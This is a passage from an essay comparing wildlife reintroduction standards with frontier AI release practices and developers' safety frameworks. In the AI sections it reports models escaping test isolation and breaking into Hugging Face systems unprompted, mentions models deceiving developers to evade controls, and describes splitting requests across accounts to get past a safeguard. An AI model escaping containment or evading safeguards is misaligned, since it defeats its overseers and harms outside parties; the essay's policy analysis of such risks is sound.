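This made the coding consistent, but it applied the practitioners' own standards to everyone else's projects. About 40% of the IUCN "successes" had got no further than breeding or good survival. The researchers also had only nine self-declared failures from which to learn what a failure looks like. To check their coding, they emailed 108 authors and got 37 replies, which gave them ten usable comparisons. Their coding matched the author's view in three, was more cautious or undecided in five, and was too generous in two. These results are mildly reassuring, but ten cases are too few to settle much.

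Removing cases with missing data and two extreme outliers, one of them a release of 6,000 bison, left 257 translocations. Of these, 72% succeeded. The success rate rose from around 50% in the early 1980s to about 75% by around 1990, and then seems to have leveled off.

Morris and colleagues could not find any single change in practice that accounted for the rise. The obvious explanation is that conservationists got better at reintroductions. They may also have started avoiding difficult cases, since releases outside a species' known range became a smaller share of the total. Morris and colleagues also raise the possibility that authors became more generous in judging success.

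Their second measure, growth rate, gives some support to that suspicion. For 87 translocations, they divided the change in numbers since release by the number of animals released and the years elapsed, then adjusted for the species' generation length. Growth rates did not improve over time. Recent populations have had less time to settle and breed, so this does not prove that authors lowered their standards, but it is a reason to doubt that the whole rise was real. Fischer and Lindenmayer, who covered the two decades before 2000, also saw no improvement in reintroductions.

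Projects that released captive-bred animals had a success rate of 76%, compared with 70% for projects that used wild animals. Yet the captive-bred populations shrank on average, while the wild-sourced ones grew. Morris and colleagues suggest that people who have put years into a breeding program may judge its results leniently.

The number of animals released mattered most, and geography had the next clearest effect. Translocations in Oceania were more likely to fail, probably because introduced predators and other invasive species are hard to remove there. Translocations in Europe and North America did slightly better than those elsewhere. Many North American projects move species that are common globally and only locally at risk, which should be easier. Countries with little perceived corruption did surprisingly badly, mainly because they include Australia and New Zealand.

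Harding and colleagues used the practitioners' own ratings and found no overall difference between regions, and Oceania did not stand out for failures. Either the regional pattern is weaker than Morris and colleagues thought, or it disappears when teams rate their own projects.

### Comparing released animals with wild ones

A success rate does not show how well released animals did compared with others of their species. *The fitness consequences of wildlife conservation translocations* (Gross, Wilson and Wolak, 2023) therefore reviews studies that compared released animals with wild ones of the same species already living at the site. It covers 171 studies of 101 species, with 821 comparisons of movement, body condition, growth, survival or reproduction.

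The released animals had 64% lower odds of outperforming the wild residents (odds ratio 0.36, 95% credible interval 0.16 to 0.66). Odds are easy to misread as chances. If half the wild residents survived a winter, an odds ratio of 0.36 would mean that about 26% of the released animals did, with an interval from 14% to 40%.

Whether a project is reported as a success also depends on what the team measures. Gross and colleagues describe a project in which translocated desert tortoises survived as well as the residents and were in similar condition four years later, so a team that tracked only survival would have reported a success. But when researchers determined the fathers of 92 offspring, none was a translocated male.

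The overall finding covers only releases into existing populations, because a true reintroduction has no wild residents to compare with. Fish supplied 342 of the 821 comparisons and mammals only 91. When the researchers removed 56 outlying results, the credible interval widened to include no difference, but they kept the outliers in the main analysis because they had found no errors in them. They also found signs of publication bias. The finding suggests that being moved is hard on animals, but it does not mean that most such projects are pointless, because newcomers that do worse than residents can still help a small population by adding to its numbers.

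### How teams report on themselves

The IUCN case reports that Morris and colleagues used contain 188 self-ratings. Authors called 42 projects highly successful, 67 successful, 70 partially successful and 9 failures, a failure rate of about 5%.

Leaving out the partial successes raises the IUCN failure rate to 9 in 118, or 8%. Among the journal papers with clear outcomes, coded to the same standard, 64 of 163 projects failed, or 39%. At that rate, about 46 of the 118 IUCN projects would have failed, not 9.

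The two sets contain different projects, so the missing 37 are not all concealed failures. Some teams may never have submitted a report because they had no good results, and a stricter judge might have called some of the "partially successful" projects failures. Morris and colleagues suggest that teams may avoid or delay announcing bad news because conservation money is scarce. The journals are probably biased too, so 39% is not reliable either.

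Harding and colleagues, working with more cases from the same series, counted even fewer failures, 8 in 341 (about 2%). This is odd because Morris and colleagues found nine failures among land vertebrates alone, while Harding and colleagues also included plants, fish and invertebrates. Harding and colleagues excluded a few cases with missing or unusable scores, which might explain the difference. They also noticed that 63 teams had written that it was too early to judge their project but scored it anyway, 21 of them as "successful" or "highly successful".

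Teams cited partnerships and support 157 times as a reason for success and 8 times as a reason for failure. They cited staff 21 times for success and once for failure. The pattern reversed for predation and competition, cited for 5 successes and 17 failures, and for weather, cited for 4 and 15. Some of this is natural, since people rarely credit the weather when a project goes well. But it looks a lot like teams taking credit for good results and blaming circumstances for bad ones, and anyone using these reports to learn why projects fail should allow for that.

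Unknown outcomes may be a larger gap in the record than outright failures. Morris and colleagues know of only one attempt to measure publication bias in this field directly, a review of reptile and amphibian translocations in New Zealand that also tracked down unpublished projects. About 42% of the 12 translocations with published outcomes had succeeded, compared with only 8% of all 74. Failures were about equally common in both groups, at 8% and 7%. Nearly all the difference came from projects with uncertain outcomes, which made up half of the published group and 85% of the total. Most of the unpublished projects were releases whose outcomes people did not know or had never reported, rather than failures they were hiding.

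### Two projects that changed their grade

*The challenge of designing meaningful performance measures* (2025), about releases on Dirk Hartog Island in Western Australia, points out that a translocation can meet its success criteria and still fail later.

The Arabian oryx in Oman recovered after reintroduction, then declined again. Hunters had wiped out the wild oryx by 1972. Managers released captive-bred animals into the desert of central Oman in 1982, and by 1996 there were about 400 oryx. Poachers then began capturing them, many of them females, to sell alive to private collectors. By late 1998 fewer than 140 were left in the wild, most of them male, and managers took some back into captivity to protect them. In 2007 UNESCO removed the oryx sanctuary from its World Heritage List after Oman cut the protected area by 90%. It was the first site UNESCO had removed from the list.

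The Arabian oryx released in Oman survived, bred and multiplied for thirteen years under close monitoring. Almost any reviewer would have called the project a success in 1995, but would have had to call it a failure four years later. Morris and colleagues list the rescue of the Arabian oryx among conservation's most celebrated successes. That is fair for the species as a whole, which survived in captivity and in other releases, but much less accurate for Oman's wild herd.

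India's cheetah project is an example of a reintroduction that was judged too early. The country lost its own cheetahs around the middle of the twentieth century. In September 2022 it flew in eight from Namibia and put them in enclosures at Kuno National Park in Madhya Pradesh. Twelve more followed from South Africa in February 2023. The government's action plan set criteria for success in advance, as IUCN recommends, including that half the imported animals should survive the first year.

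By early August 2023, six of the twenty adults had died, along with three of the first four cubs born at Kuno. Several of the adults had infected wounds around their radio collars. Staff brought the free-ranging animals back into enclosures, where most stayed for more than a year. In September the government announced that the project had met four of its six criteria for short-term success.

The government was right about survival, since 14 of the 20 adults were still alive. But the criterion specified only how many cheetahs had to survive, not where, and these had spent much of the year behind fences with people providing for them. IUCN would hardly count that as living in the wild.

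Managers began releasing cheetahs in larger numbers again in December 2024. By November 2025 nine of the twenty imported adults had died, but the cheetahs born in India outnumbered the imported survivors, and a female born at Kuno had given birth to five cubs. India was also arranging to bring in more animals from Botswana. The project was doing better than in 2023 but was not yet self-sustaining, though a reviewer who judged it by breeding would already call it a success.

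### What AI has instead

AI has no equivalent of the 1989 survey. Incident databases are the nearest thing to a public record. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, collects mostly press reports of harm or near-harm involving AI systems. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, runs a monitor that automatically searches the news for such events.

These databases are useful for learning what kinds of things go wrong, but they can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because an increase in entries might reflect more harm, more people using AI or more press coverage. Press reports also rarely specify whether a model was in a limited preview when an incident occurred, or which safeguards were on, so they are little help in judging whether a release stage worked.

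Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The European Commission gained the power to enforce this a year later. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

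A California law in effect since 1 January 2026 requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. The reports are confidential, but the state is due to start publishing anonymized summaries in 2027.

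These duties should make disasters harder to hide, but judging from the New Zealand reptiles and amphibians, hidden disasters may be the smaller part of the problem. A developer will often have nothing it must report if its limited preview taught it nothing or its safeguards failed without hurting anyone. Regulators will also receive only incidents, with no list of the releases that went well or were never examined.

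Developers' own reports contain more detail, but as in the IUCN case studies, the team describes and grades its own project. The better reports include some outside checking. Independent security firms reviewed most of the flaws that Anthropic asked to have verified in Project Glasswing, and OpenAI published its partners' unwelcome findings about GPT-2. But developers have no shared template, and each decides what to measure and when to stop. IUCN, by contrast, asks every team in its series about its difficulties, though few admit to failing.

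Calculating a failure rate would require a count of all staged releases, including the uneventful ones, and nobody appears to keep one. Conservationists do not have a complete count either. Nason and colleagues call for an online catalog of translocation projects, partly because their survey found 20 unpublished ones. An AI catalog should be easier to compile, at least for the strongest models, because only a few companies make them and those companies usually announce each release. Unannounced previews would be harder to find.

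It would also take an agreed definition of failure. The US government suspended Claude Fable 5, for example, for most of June 2026. A reviewer who counted any forced withdrawal as a failure would count this release as one. A reviewer who asked only whether the public had the model by July would call it a success. A third, who wanted to know whether the model had done more harm than the one it replaced, would need usage records for both models, which Anthropic holds.

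## What has to be shown before a release?

Before a conservation team releases any animals, it has to show that they are likely to survive and unlikely to do serious damage. IUCN treats these as separate questions, feasibility and risk. AI developers mostly have to worry about damage, since a model will run on any suitable computer. Their safety frameworks cover some of what IUCN puts under risk and very little of the rest.

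### Six tests for a reintroduction

Planners start with what wiped the species out. IUCN wants strong evidence that they have identified the cause correctly and removed it or reduced it enough. If disease killed the animals but the team blames hunters, it can end all hunting and still lose every animal it releases. Planners also have to keep checking, because the threat can return. Oman's oryx herd grew for more than a decade before poachers came back.

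The comparison with alternatives, including doing nothing, has to cover each option's costs and risks, and its result can change over time. When a source population is large, the main risk is to the ecosystem that receives the animals. As the source population shrinks, removing animals puts it at greater risk, while the risk to the receiving ecosystem stays the same.

The habitat has to meet all the species' needs, in every season and at every stage of life. A pond that suits tadpoles is no use if the adult frogs have nowhere to feed. IUCN warns that the last place anyone found a species may not be the best place to put it back. Planners also have to check that the animals' movements will be compatible with permitted land uses.

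IUCN recognizes that people living in or near the release area have legitimate interests. Managers should not remove or release any organism without adequate measures to address those people's concerns, and should set up ways of talking to them well in advance. IUCN also recommends public relations work to win people over, and a special effort to counter opposition to an unfamiliar species. The guidelines do not give a community a veto, even if it has heard the whole case and still objects.

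The team also needs a government license to release the animals, even if it already has permission to import them. If the animals are likely to cross a border, including a formally recognized tribal boundary, the plan should comply with the rules on both sides.

Finally, the team normally needs assured funding for all essential work over an adequate period. IUCN adds that the team may also need money to shut the project down or repair damage the animals have done. Funding that covers only the release and the first year of radio collars would not be enough.

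### The rule on risk

In an IUCN risk assessment, planners list possible harms. They also consider how unsure they are about each harm's likelihood and severity, what dangers they may have missed, how competent the team is, and whether several harms could combine. The effort they put into the assessment should be proportional to the risks they identify.

They then weigh the risk against the expected benefits. An AI model has no indigenous range, so the natural standard to try is the stricter one IUCN applies to releases outside a species' indigenous range. Under that standard, a release does not go ahead if the risk is high or if there is substantial uncertainty about it.

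Planners can both balance risks against benefits and refuse to proceed under uncertainty, though the two might seem to conflict. The most sensible way to combine them is probably to balance when planners can roughly estimate both sides, and to stop when they can't estimate the risk well enough to compare it with the benefits.

### Do the tests predict anything?

Some evidence supports the first test. *Predictors of past avian translocation outcomes inform feasibility of future efforts* (Skikne, Borker and colleagues, 2020) used a database of conservation translocations covering 176 bird species at 680 sites. Three quarters of the releases had no recorded survival outcome, so the main analysis covered 434 releases of 68 species. The researchers modeled how many birds were alive a year after each release, allowing for differences between species and between sites.

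Survival was higher where managers had fully dealt with the threat that caused the original decline than where they had dealt with it partly or not at all. It was also higher in protected areas. The analysis accounted for other influences, such as the year and the number of birds released, but teams that fully remove a threat may also be better funded or more skilled in ways the database does not record. One year is also a short time over which to judge the survival of a long-lived bird.

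Wolf and colleagues' survey linked success to habitat quality, which supports the habitat test. The requirements for licenses, money and local support seem to be based more on experience than on statistics.

Survival studies don't measure whether released animals harm anything else. Skikne and colleagues found no evidence that birds survived less well outside their indigenous range. This is encouraging for managers trying to save a species from climate change, but a bird that thrives somewhere new could also become invasive. The best evidence for IUCN's tests therefore concerns survival, which matters less for AI than the risk of harm to others.

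### What the AI companies require

AI safety frameworks start from what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* defines a capability threshold as the point at which an ability would pose a severe risk and require new protections. A developer can normally still release a model that crosses a threshold, but must have specific safeguards in place, such as filters on the model's output or better security against theft of its weights.

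The developer may then write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system poses acceptable risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes three usual kinds of argument. The developer can argue that the model cannot do the dangerous thing, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it could, or that the model is unlikely to try. As models improve, the first argument becomes harder to make, so developers have to rely more on the other two.

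OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) has two levels of capability. A model at the High level needs safeguards before deployment, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards and makes recommendations, but OpenAI's management decides.

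OpenAI first applied the Critical level in 2026. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in an upcoming model, Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, given suitable tools and access, the model could find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without a human directing each stage. OpenAI released the model broadly as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and said in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it had significantly strengthened the protections.

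OpenAI can release a model rated "critical" if its safeguards reduce the risk enough. The rating describes what the model could do with the right tools and access, while the release decision depends on the risk that remains after the safeguards. This is a reasonable approach, and IUCN also lets planners reduce a risk before they judge it. But the decision is then only as good as the evidence about the safeguards. When OpenAI limited access to Astra's strongest hacking tools, it was evidently willing to inconvenience some customers to reduce the risk. It warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported.

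Another unreleased OpenAI model had already caused harm outside the company. During internal hacking tests with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. A test only on release day would have come too late to prevent this. On 18 August OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

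Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels in its *Frontier Safety Framework*. In April 2026 it added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels. These trigger a proportionate assessment when a risk is significant but not yet critical, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update. The company's process includes an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). An internal governance body must approve a safety case before any broad deployment, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary from a site that tracks company policies.

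Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, has four thresholds. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The second is for models that can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind. The third covers AI systems that people trust with sensitive work and could plausibly commit catastrophic sabotage. The fourth covers models that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. Hacking has no threshold of its own, although it was the reason Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview.

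Anthropic recommends that a developer at any of these thresholds make a "strong argument" that the model will not make catastrophe significantly more likely. It presents this as a standard for the whole industry and does not promise to meet it alone. Earlier versions of its policy committed Anthropic to reducing its own models' risks to an acceptable level, whatever competitors did. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

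Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those already analyzed. The reports must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other companies' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report. Anthropic must get an outside review if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out important information. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls "highly capable" a very high bar.

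Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" without a way to measure severity. The scores cover versions published by 2025 and measure written commitments, which a company might far exceed or fail to meet.

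### Where the frameworks fall short of the IUCN tests

The table pairs each IUCN test with the closest requirement in the three companies' frameworks, or in law where the frameworks have nothing comparable. The pairings are inferences, because none of the companies wrote its framework with wildlife in mind.

| IUCN test | Closest AI requirement | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the cause of the earlier loss | Safeguards against known dangers | A duty to explain and fix the last failure before the next release |
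| Compare alternatives, including doing nothing | Anthropic's explanation of why benefits justify risks | A comparison with waiting, releasing less or not releasing |
| Check the habitat for every life stage | Capability tests and product safeguards | A check on whether hospitals, software maintainers and others can cope |
| Address affected people's concerns | Outside expert review, in some cases | A role for the people who would suffer the harm |
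| Get a government license | Published frameworks, under EU and California rules | Permission from anyone outside the company |
| Secure funding for the project's life | Anthropic's officer oversees resources for its policy | Money reserved for monitoring, withdrawal and repair |
| Stop if risk is high or too uncertain | Thresholds, safety cases and "strong arguments" | A measurable level of risk that would stop a release |

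The missing comparison between releasing a model and holding it back is probably the easiest gap to close. Anthropic already has to discuss the benefits, "if any", of keeping its existing models or advancing further, but only when it considers the industry's overall risk high and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own share of that risk is small. In a few pages, it could do the same for every major release and add what users would lose if they kept the current model for another three months.

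Consent is much harder, because a hosted model can affect people in nearly every country, most of whom have never heard of it, and no developer could ask them all. Even IUCN does not demand consent from the few thousand people around a release site. A developer could still do what IUCN does ask, which is to identify the groups most likely to be hurt, hear their objections and publish what it changed as a result. For a model that can hack, those groups would include hospitals, water companies and the volunteers who maintain open-source software.

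A license can partly stand in for consent, because the officials who issue it are supposed to represent the public. Current rules don't require a license. The June 2026 executive order created a voluntary process. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the baseline requirements of several AI laws, including California's, but publishing such a document is different from asking permission. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine under an unclear standard gives companies a good reason to promise as little as possible in their frameworks.

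A licensing authority might lack people who understand the models, or it might favor companies with friends in government. If it made developers wait without telling them what they must show, it would deserve the kind of objection OpenAI raised over GPT-5.6. IUCN's license comes at the end of a procedure that sets out most of what applicants need to prepare.

### Preparing the place that receives the model

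Conservationists can do a lot to prepare a site before the animals arrive, such as restoring vegetation or removing predators. The closest AI equivalent is to fix vulnerable software before giving the public a model that is good at finding flaws. OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", in which defenders can use advanced AI to find and repair weaknesses before the same abilities become widely available to attackers. Project Glasswing was an attempt to do this.

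Restoring habitat mainly protects the released animals from hazards at the site, whereas patching protects existing software from people using the released model. In that respect, patching might be more like farmers putting up fences before wolves return. In all of these cases, people outside the releasing team have to do much of the work, so the team cannot set the schedule alone.

Patching also gives less lasting protection than a fence, because programmers keep writing new code and a later model may find flaws that the current one missed. A patch does nothing until people install it, which hospitals with old equipment may be unable to do. Publishing a patch can also help attackers find the flaw it fixes, so partial preparation could leave the organizations slowest to install it worse off than before.

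In Glasswing, maintainers fixed flaws far more slowly than the model found them. A developer that takes the habitat test seriously would base its release date on the pace of repairs. If more money or better proposed fixes would speed up repairs, providing them might improve safety as much as another round of tests on the model.

For models that could help create new chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to an attack and give policymakers recommendations for early detection and response. This seems to be the closest any of the three frameworks comes to habitat restoration, though Anthropic does not make release depend on whether anyone acts on the recommendations.

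The requirement that habitat suit every life stage is also useful for AI releases, because a model may be far more dangerous six months after release than on the first day, once users have given it new tools and instructions and connected it to other software. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues argue in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that developers must consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses. They found that most organizations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

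### A worked example

Suppose a developer has built a hosted model that is very good at finding software flaws. In widely used open-source programs it has found 1,200 serious flaws that human reviewers have confirmed. The developer's current public model can find only 150 of them. About 400 are in software that attackers can reach over the internet. Maintainers can fix 40 a week, and the developer expects a competitor to release a similar model in 26 weeks. (All the numbers are invented.)

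The developer starts by examining its last failure. Criminals got the current model to build an attack tool by splitting the work into requests that each looked harmless, and investigators found that the safeguard had checked each request separately. The new safeguard checks whole conversations. Outside testers could not repeat the old attack, but they succeeded when they spread the requests across several accounts. The developer has correctly identified the cause but has not yet reduced it enough.

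The developer then compares four options. It could keep the model private and send maintainers the flaws it finds. It could give access to vetted security teams, who could also check private code that the developer never sees. It could release the model to everyone but block hacking work, or release it without that block. Ordinary users lose little if the model stays private for a few weeks. Keeping it private becomes riskier as the competitor's release approaches, because others will then easily find any flaws that haven't been fixed.

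The habitat results are mixed. Large cloud companies can install a patch within days, but some hospitals have devices that nobody can update. The model seems manageable as a chatbot with hacking work blocked, but it is much more dangerous as an agent that works unattended with a full set of tools, which is how most customers will eventually want to use it.

The developer consults the people a release might harm. Hospitals ask for early warnings and temporary protection for the devices they can't patch. Maintainers want no more than 40 reports a week, each with a proposed fix. The developer agrees to both groups' requests and pays for the work. It has addressed their concerns in IUCN's sense, even though two hospital groups still oppose any release.

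The United States has no license to apply for, so the developer offers the model to the government for voluntary testing and records the licensing test as unmet. It also sets aside two years of funding for monitoring, grants to maintainers, and refunds if it has to withdraw the model.

The developer decides to give vetted security teams access now but refuses an unrestricted public release. It cannot release a public version with hacking work blocked until testers can no longer get past the safeguard by using several accounts and maintainers have fixed the 400 most exposed flaws. At 40 a week, the fixes will take at least ten weeks, plus time for people to install the patches.

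Maintainers would need 30 weeks to fix every flaw. By week 26, they would have fixed 1,040 and the competitor's model could expose the other 160 anyway, so the developer would achieve much less by holding its own model back any longer. If the competitor were only eight weeks away, maintainers would have time for just 320 fixes, and the developer would be tempted to release before they had dealt with the worst flaws. The decision therefore depends heavily on a forecast of the competitor's timing. Somebody outside the company should check that forecast, because the developer has a commercial reason to get it wrong.

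### Would any strong model pass?

One objection is that a rule against releasing under substantial uncertainty would block nearly every important model. Nobody can list everything that a general-purpose system might do for hundreds of millions of users. Developers have trouble even with the narrower question of whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). If such doubts were enough to stop a release, the public would lose much useful software, and cautious companies would lose customers to reckless ones.

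IUCN would scale the assessment to the risk rather than demand zero risk. It describes some small community projects to return a species that is neither rare nor declining as "low cost, low risk, least regret". The guidelines still apply to these projects, but planners can put much less work into the assessment. IUCN also accepts that no animal can be free of parasites and infections. If a team takes reasonable precautions and keeps stress down, disease is rarely a reason to call the project unfeasible.

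In the same way, a developer could release a faster or cheaper version of a public model after a short check that it had gained no dangerous abilities. The developer would need a full study only for a model that might cross a threshold, or for one whose weights it planned to publish, since it could not recall them later. Most releases would pass within days. The developer would hold back a few of the strongest models, or some of their features, until it had better evidence.

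Uncertainty can also trigger extra duties instead of a ban. Anthropic had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to rely solely on its judgment about the threshold. OpenAI's announcement that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra led to several more weeks of evaluation, and neither company stopped for good.

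The weakness of proportionality is that the effort put into an assessment depends on the risk planners have already identified, so a developer that looks less carefully will find less and can then claim that it needs only a brief assessment. Every new model therefore needs a minimum set of tests before anyone decides how much further to look. IUCN would also count the team's competence as part of the risk, so a company that had recently let a model break out of its test environment should face a longer assessment.

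The point about competitors is harder to answer. Conservationists seldom have to worry that someone else will release the same animals if they don't. If an AI developer holds back a model, the public may get a similar one from a company with weaker safeguards, and a fair comparison of alternatives has to include that possibility. But every developer can make this argument at once. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies measuring their risk against one another's could weaken their standards together. If each release adds 10% to the existing danger, no single release looks very important, but eight releases more than double the danger.

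## Does a sheltered first release work better than a direct one?

The best-supported benefit of a sheltered release is that the animals stay closer to the release site. The evidence that they also live longer is much weaker, and time in a pen seems to harm animals of some species. AI developers who begin with a limited preview also rely on a protected start, though usually to protect the public rather than the model.

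### A soft release, step by step

*Return to 1616* (Cowen, Sims and colleagues, 2023) describes a soft release of dibblers, small marsupials that eat insects, on Dirk Hartog Island in Western Australia. In October 2021 the team brought nine animals from a breeding program at Perth Zoo and put each in its own 2.4-meter-square pen.

The pens stood where the dibblers were going to live. Each enclosed a spreading shrub with deep leaf litter, where the animal could hide and hunt, and had plastic walls too smooth to climb. Newly moved animals are often disoriented, and many immediately head back toward where they came from. A pen holds them until the urge to return weakens, while they get used to the local conditions.

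For ten nights the team gave the dibblers fresh water and much the same food they had eaten at the zoo. Feeding keeps an animal in good condition while it learns to feed itself, but IUCN warns that drawing animals together around food can spread disease.

Some teams add training, mainly for animals born in captivity that have never met a predator or caught prey. IUCN wants teams to test whether the training works, since it may not. Before returning captive-born golden lion tamarins to Brazil, conservationists tried to prepare them for forest life. The preparation seems to have done little for their survival, and help after release mattered more.

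The dibbler team weighed its animals regularly and had set limits on weight loss in advance. If a dibbler lost more than 10% of its weight in five days, the team would weigh it again three days later. If it had then lost more than another 5%, or more than 20% in total, they would release it early. They would do this because the pen itself was a likely cause of the weight loss, whereas an AI developer whose preview went badly would close off access. All nine dibblers survived, and after some early weight loss they kept or gained weight.

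The team then removed the walls. Other teams open a door and let the animal leave when it chooses, so it doesn't have to be handled again.

The last step is to withdraw any food or shelter that managers have left in place, since the animals eventually have to live without it. On Dirk Hartog Island, the team gave greater stick-nest rats artificial nests instead of pens. The rats used the nests at first, and some bred in them. They later abandoned the nests but stayed nearby, so the team didn't have to decide when to end the support.

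### What 17 comparisons found

Resende, Viana-Junior and colleagues (2021), in *What is better for animal conservation translocation programs*, looked for studies that had tried both soft and hard release and measured the difference. They found 1,119 papers, of which only 17 qualified. These provided 61 comparisons across ten mammal, four reptile and three bird species.

The researchers expressed each comparison as a standardized mean difference, which is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual animals vary. A positive number favors soft release. The overall result was 0.44, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.76.

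The paper's abstract mistakenly describes this as soft release being approximately 40% better. A percentage improvement depends on the animals' average and how much they vary, so it can't be calculated from the effect size alone. Suppose hard-released lizards settle 1,000 meters from the release site on average, with a standard deviation of 300 meters. The paper's effect of 0.78 for movement would then mean that soft-released lizards settle 234 meters closer, an improvement of 23%. If the standard deviation were 100 meters, the same effect would be an improvement of only 8%.

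It is more useful to imagine picking one soft-released and one hard-released animal at random and asking which did better. If outcomes follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with the same spread in both groups, the soft-released animal wins with probability

Φ(d/√2)

Here d is the standardized mean difference, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The probability is 62% when d is 0.44, compared with 50% if the methods did not differ.

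| Comparisons | Number | Effect | 95% interval | Soft-released animal does better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 61 | 0.44 | 0.11 to 0.76 | 62% |
| Movement only | 31 | 0.78 | 0.37 to 1.19 | 71% |
| Reptiles | 23 | 0.75 | 0.19 to 1.32 | 70% |
| Mammals | 31 | 0.37 | −0.08 to 0.82 | 60% |
| Birds | 7 | 0.02 | −0.77 to 0.82 | 51% |

(The last column is a conversion from the paper's effects, not a result it reports.)

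Half of the comparisons concerned movement, and the researchers counted staying close to the release site as success. Only nine measured survival, and those showed no significant difference. The comparisons of body weight, physiology and recapture rates showed none either. None of the 17 studies measured whether a viable population resulted. Resende and colleagues doubt that movement is the best measure of success. Their doubt is reasonable, because an animal that leaves a bad site may be making a sensible choice.

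The evidence for differences between kinds of animal is weaker than it looks. A formal test found no significant difference among the three groups, although reptiles seem to gain a lot from pens and birds nothing, and seven comparisons are too few to show much about birds. Resende and colleagues also report a benefit for land animals and none for aquatic ones. Their estimate was higher for aquatic animals (0.53 against 0.41), but they had too few aquatic cases to be sure it was above zero.

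The effect also varies a lot around the average. The researchers' estimates of variation in the true effect, both within and between studies, imply a standard deviation of about 0.7. If the true effects follow a bell curve around 0.44, hard release would be the better method in roughly a quarter of comparisons. A manager who always built pens would usually choose the better method, but in those cases would spend extra money for a worse result.

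A systematic review of 130 snake translocations adds some support for pens. The odds of a good short-term outcome were better when teams delayed the release, but they also rose with several other tactics. Teams tended to use some of these tactics together, so the review could not show that the delay was responsible.

IUCN's advice fits this evidence well. IUCN considers holding animals at the release site most likely to help those bred in captivity, but says this "should never be assumed to be useful without evidence".

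### When a pen makes no difference, or does harm

The long-term survival of the hihi, a New Zealand songbird, fell after a delayed release. Resende and colleagues list this case among the failures of soft release, along with an attempt involving two species of hare-wallaby, small relatives of the kangaroo. They attribute such failures partly to the stress of captivity, which can leave an animal less able to adapt.

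The Dirk Hartog team later released both species of hare-wallaby without pens. Only one of the first 24 animals died in nine months, so neither species needs a pen to get established. The comparison doesn't prove that pens caused the earlier failure, because the sites were different and managers were clearing Dirk Hartog Island of feral cats.

The case that least fits the theory behind soft release comes from an air force base in Oklahoma, where construction was destroying the habitat of Texas horned lizards. In an earlier study, biologists had moved 17 adults and released them directly, and an estimated 16% survived a year. *Soft Release Translocation of Texas Horned Lizards* (DeGregorio, Moody and Myers, 2020) tested holding lizards in pens for two weeks before release.

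As hoped, the penned adults moved no more after release than the lizards already living there, but their estimated annual survival was 5%, against 57% for the residents. The released young lizards traveled more than three times as far each day as young residents, 4.5 meters against 1.3, but survived just as well.

The adult figure is very uncertain. The team had only six penned adults, two of which died, and the 95% interval runs from 1% to 59%. The study could not show that pens were worse than direct release. Still, it did not find the link between wandering less and living longer that the usual argument for a pen relies on. DeGregorio and colleagues could not explain what did affect survival. They also had no hard-released juveniles for comparison, so the young lizards might have done just as well without a pen.

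Morandini and Koprowski (2023), in *Using a substitute species to inform translocation of an endangered territorial mammal*, compared sheltered and direct release in red squirrels in Arizona. They kept 12 squirrels in enclosures for five days before release, with about 400 spruce cones and other food, and released 42 others without this period. They found no difference in survival, in the distance the squirrels moved or in how long they took to settle. Twelve animals are too few to rule out a modest benefit. The directly released squirrels also had a little shelter, because they spent their first night at the site in a closed box with food and bedding.

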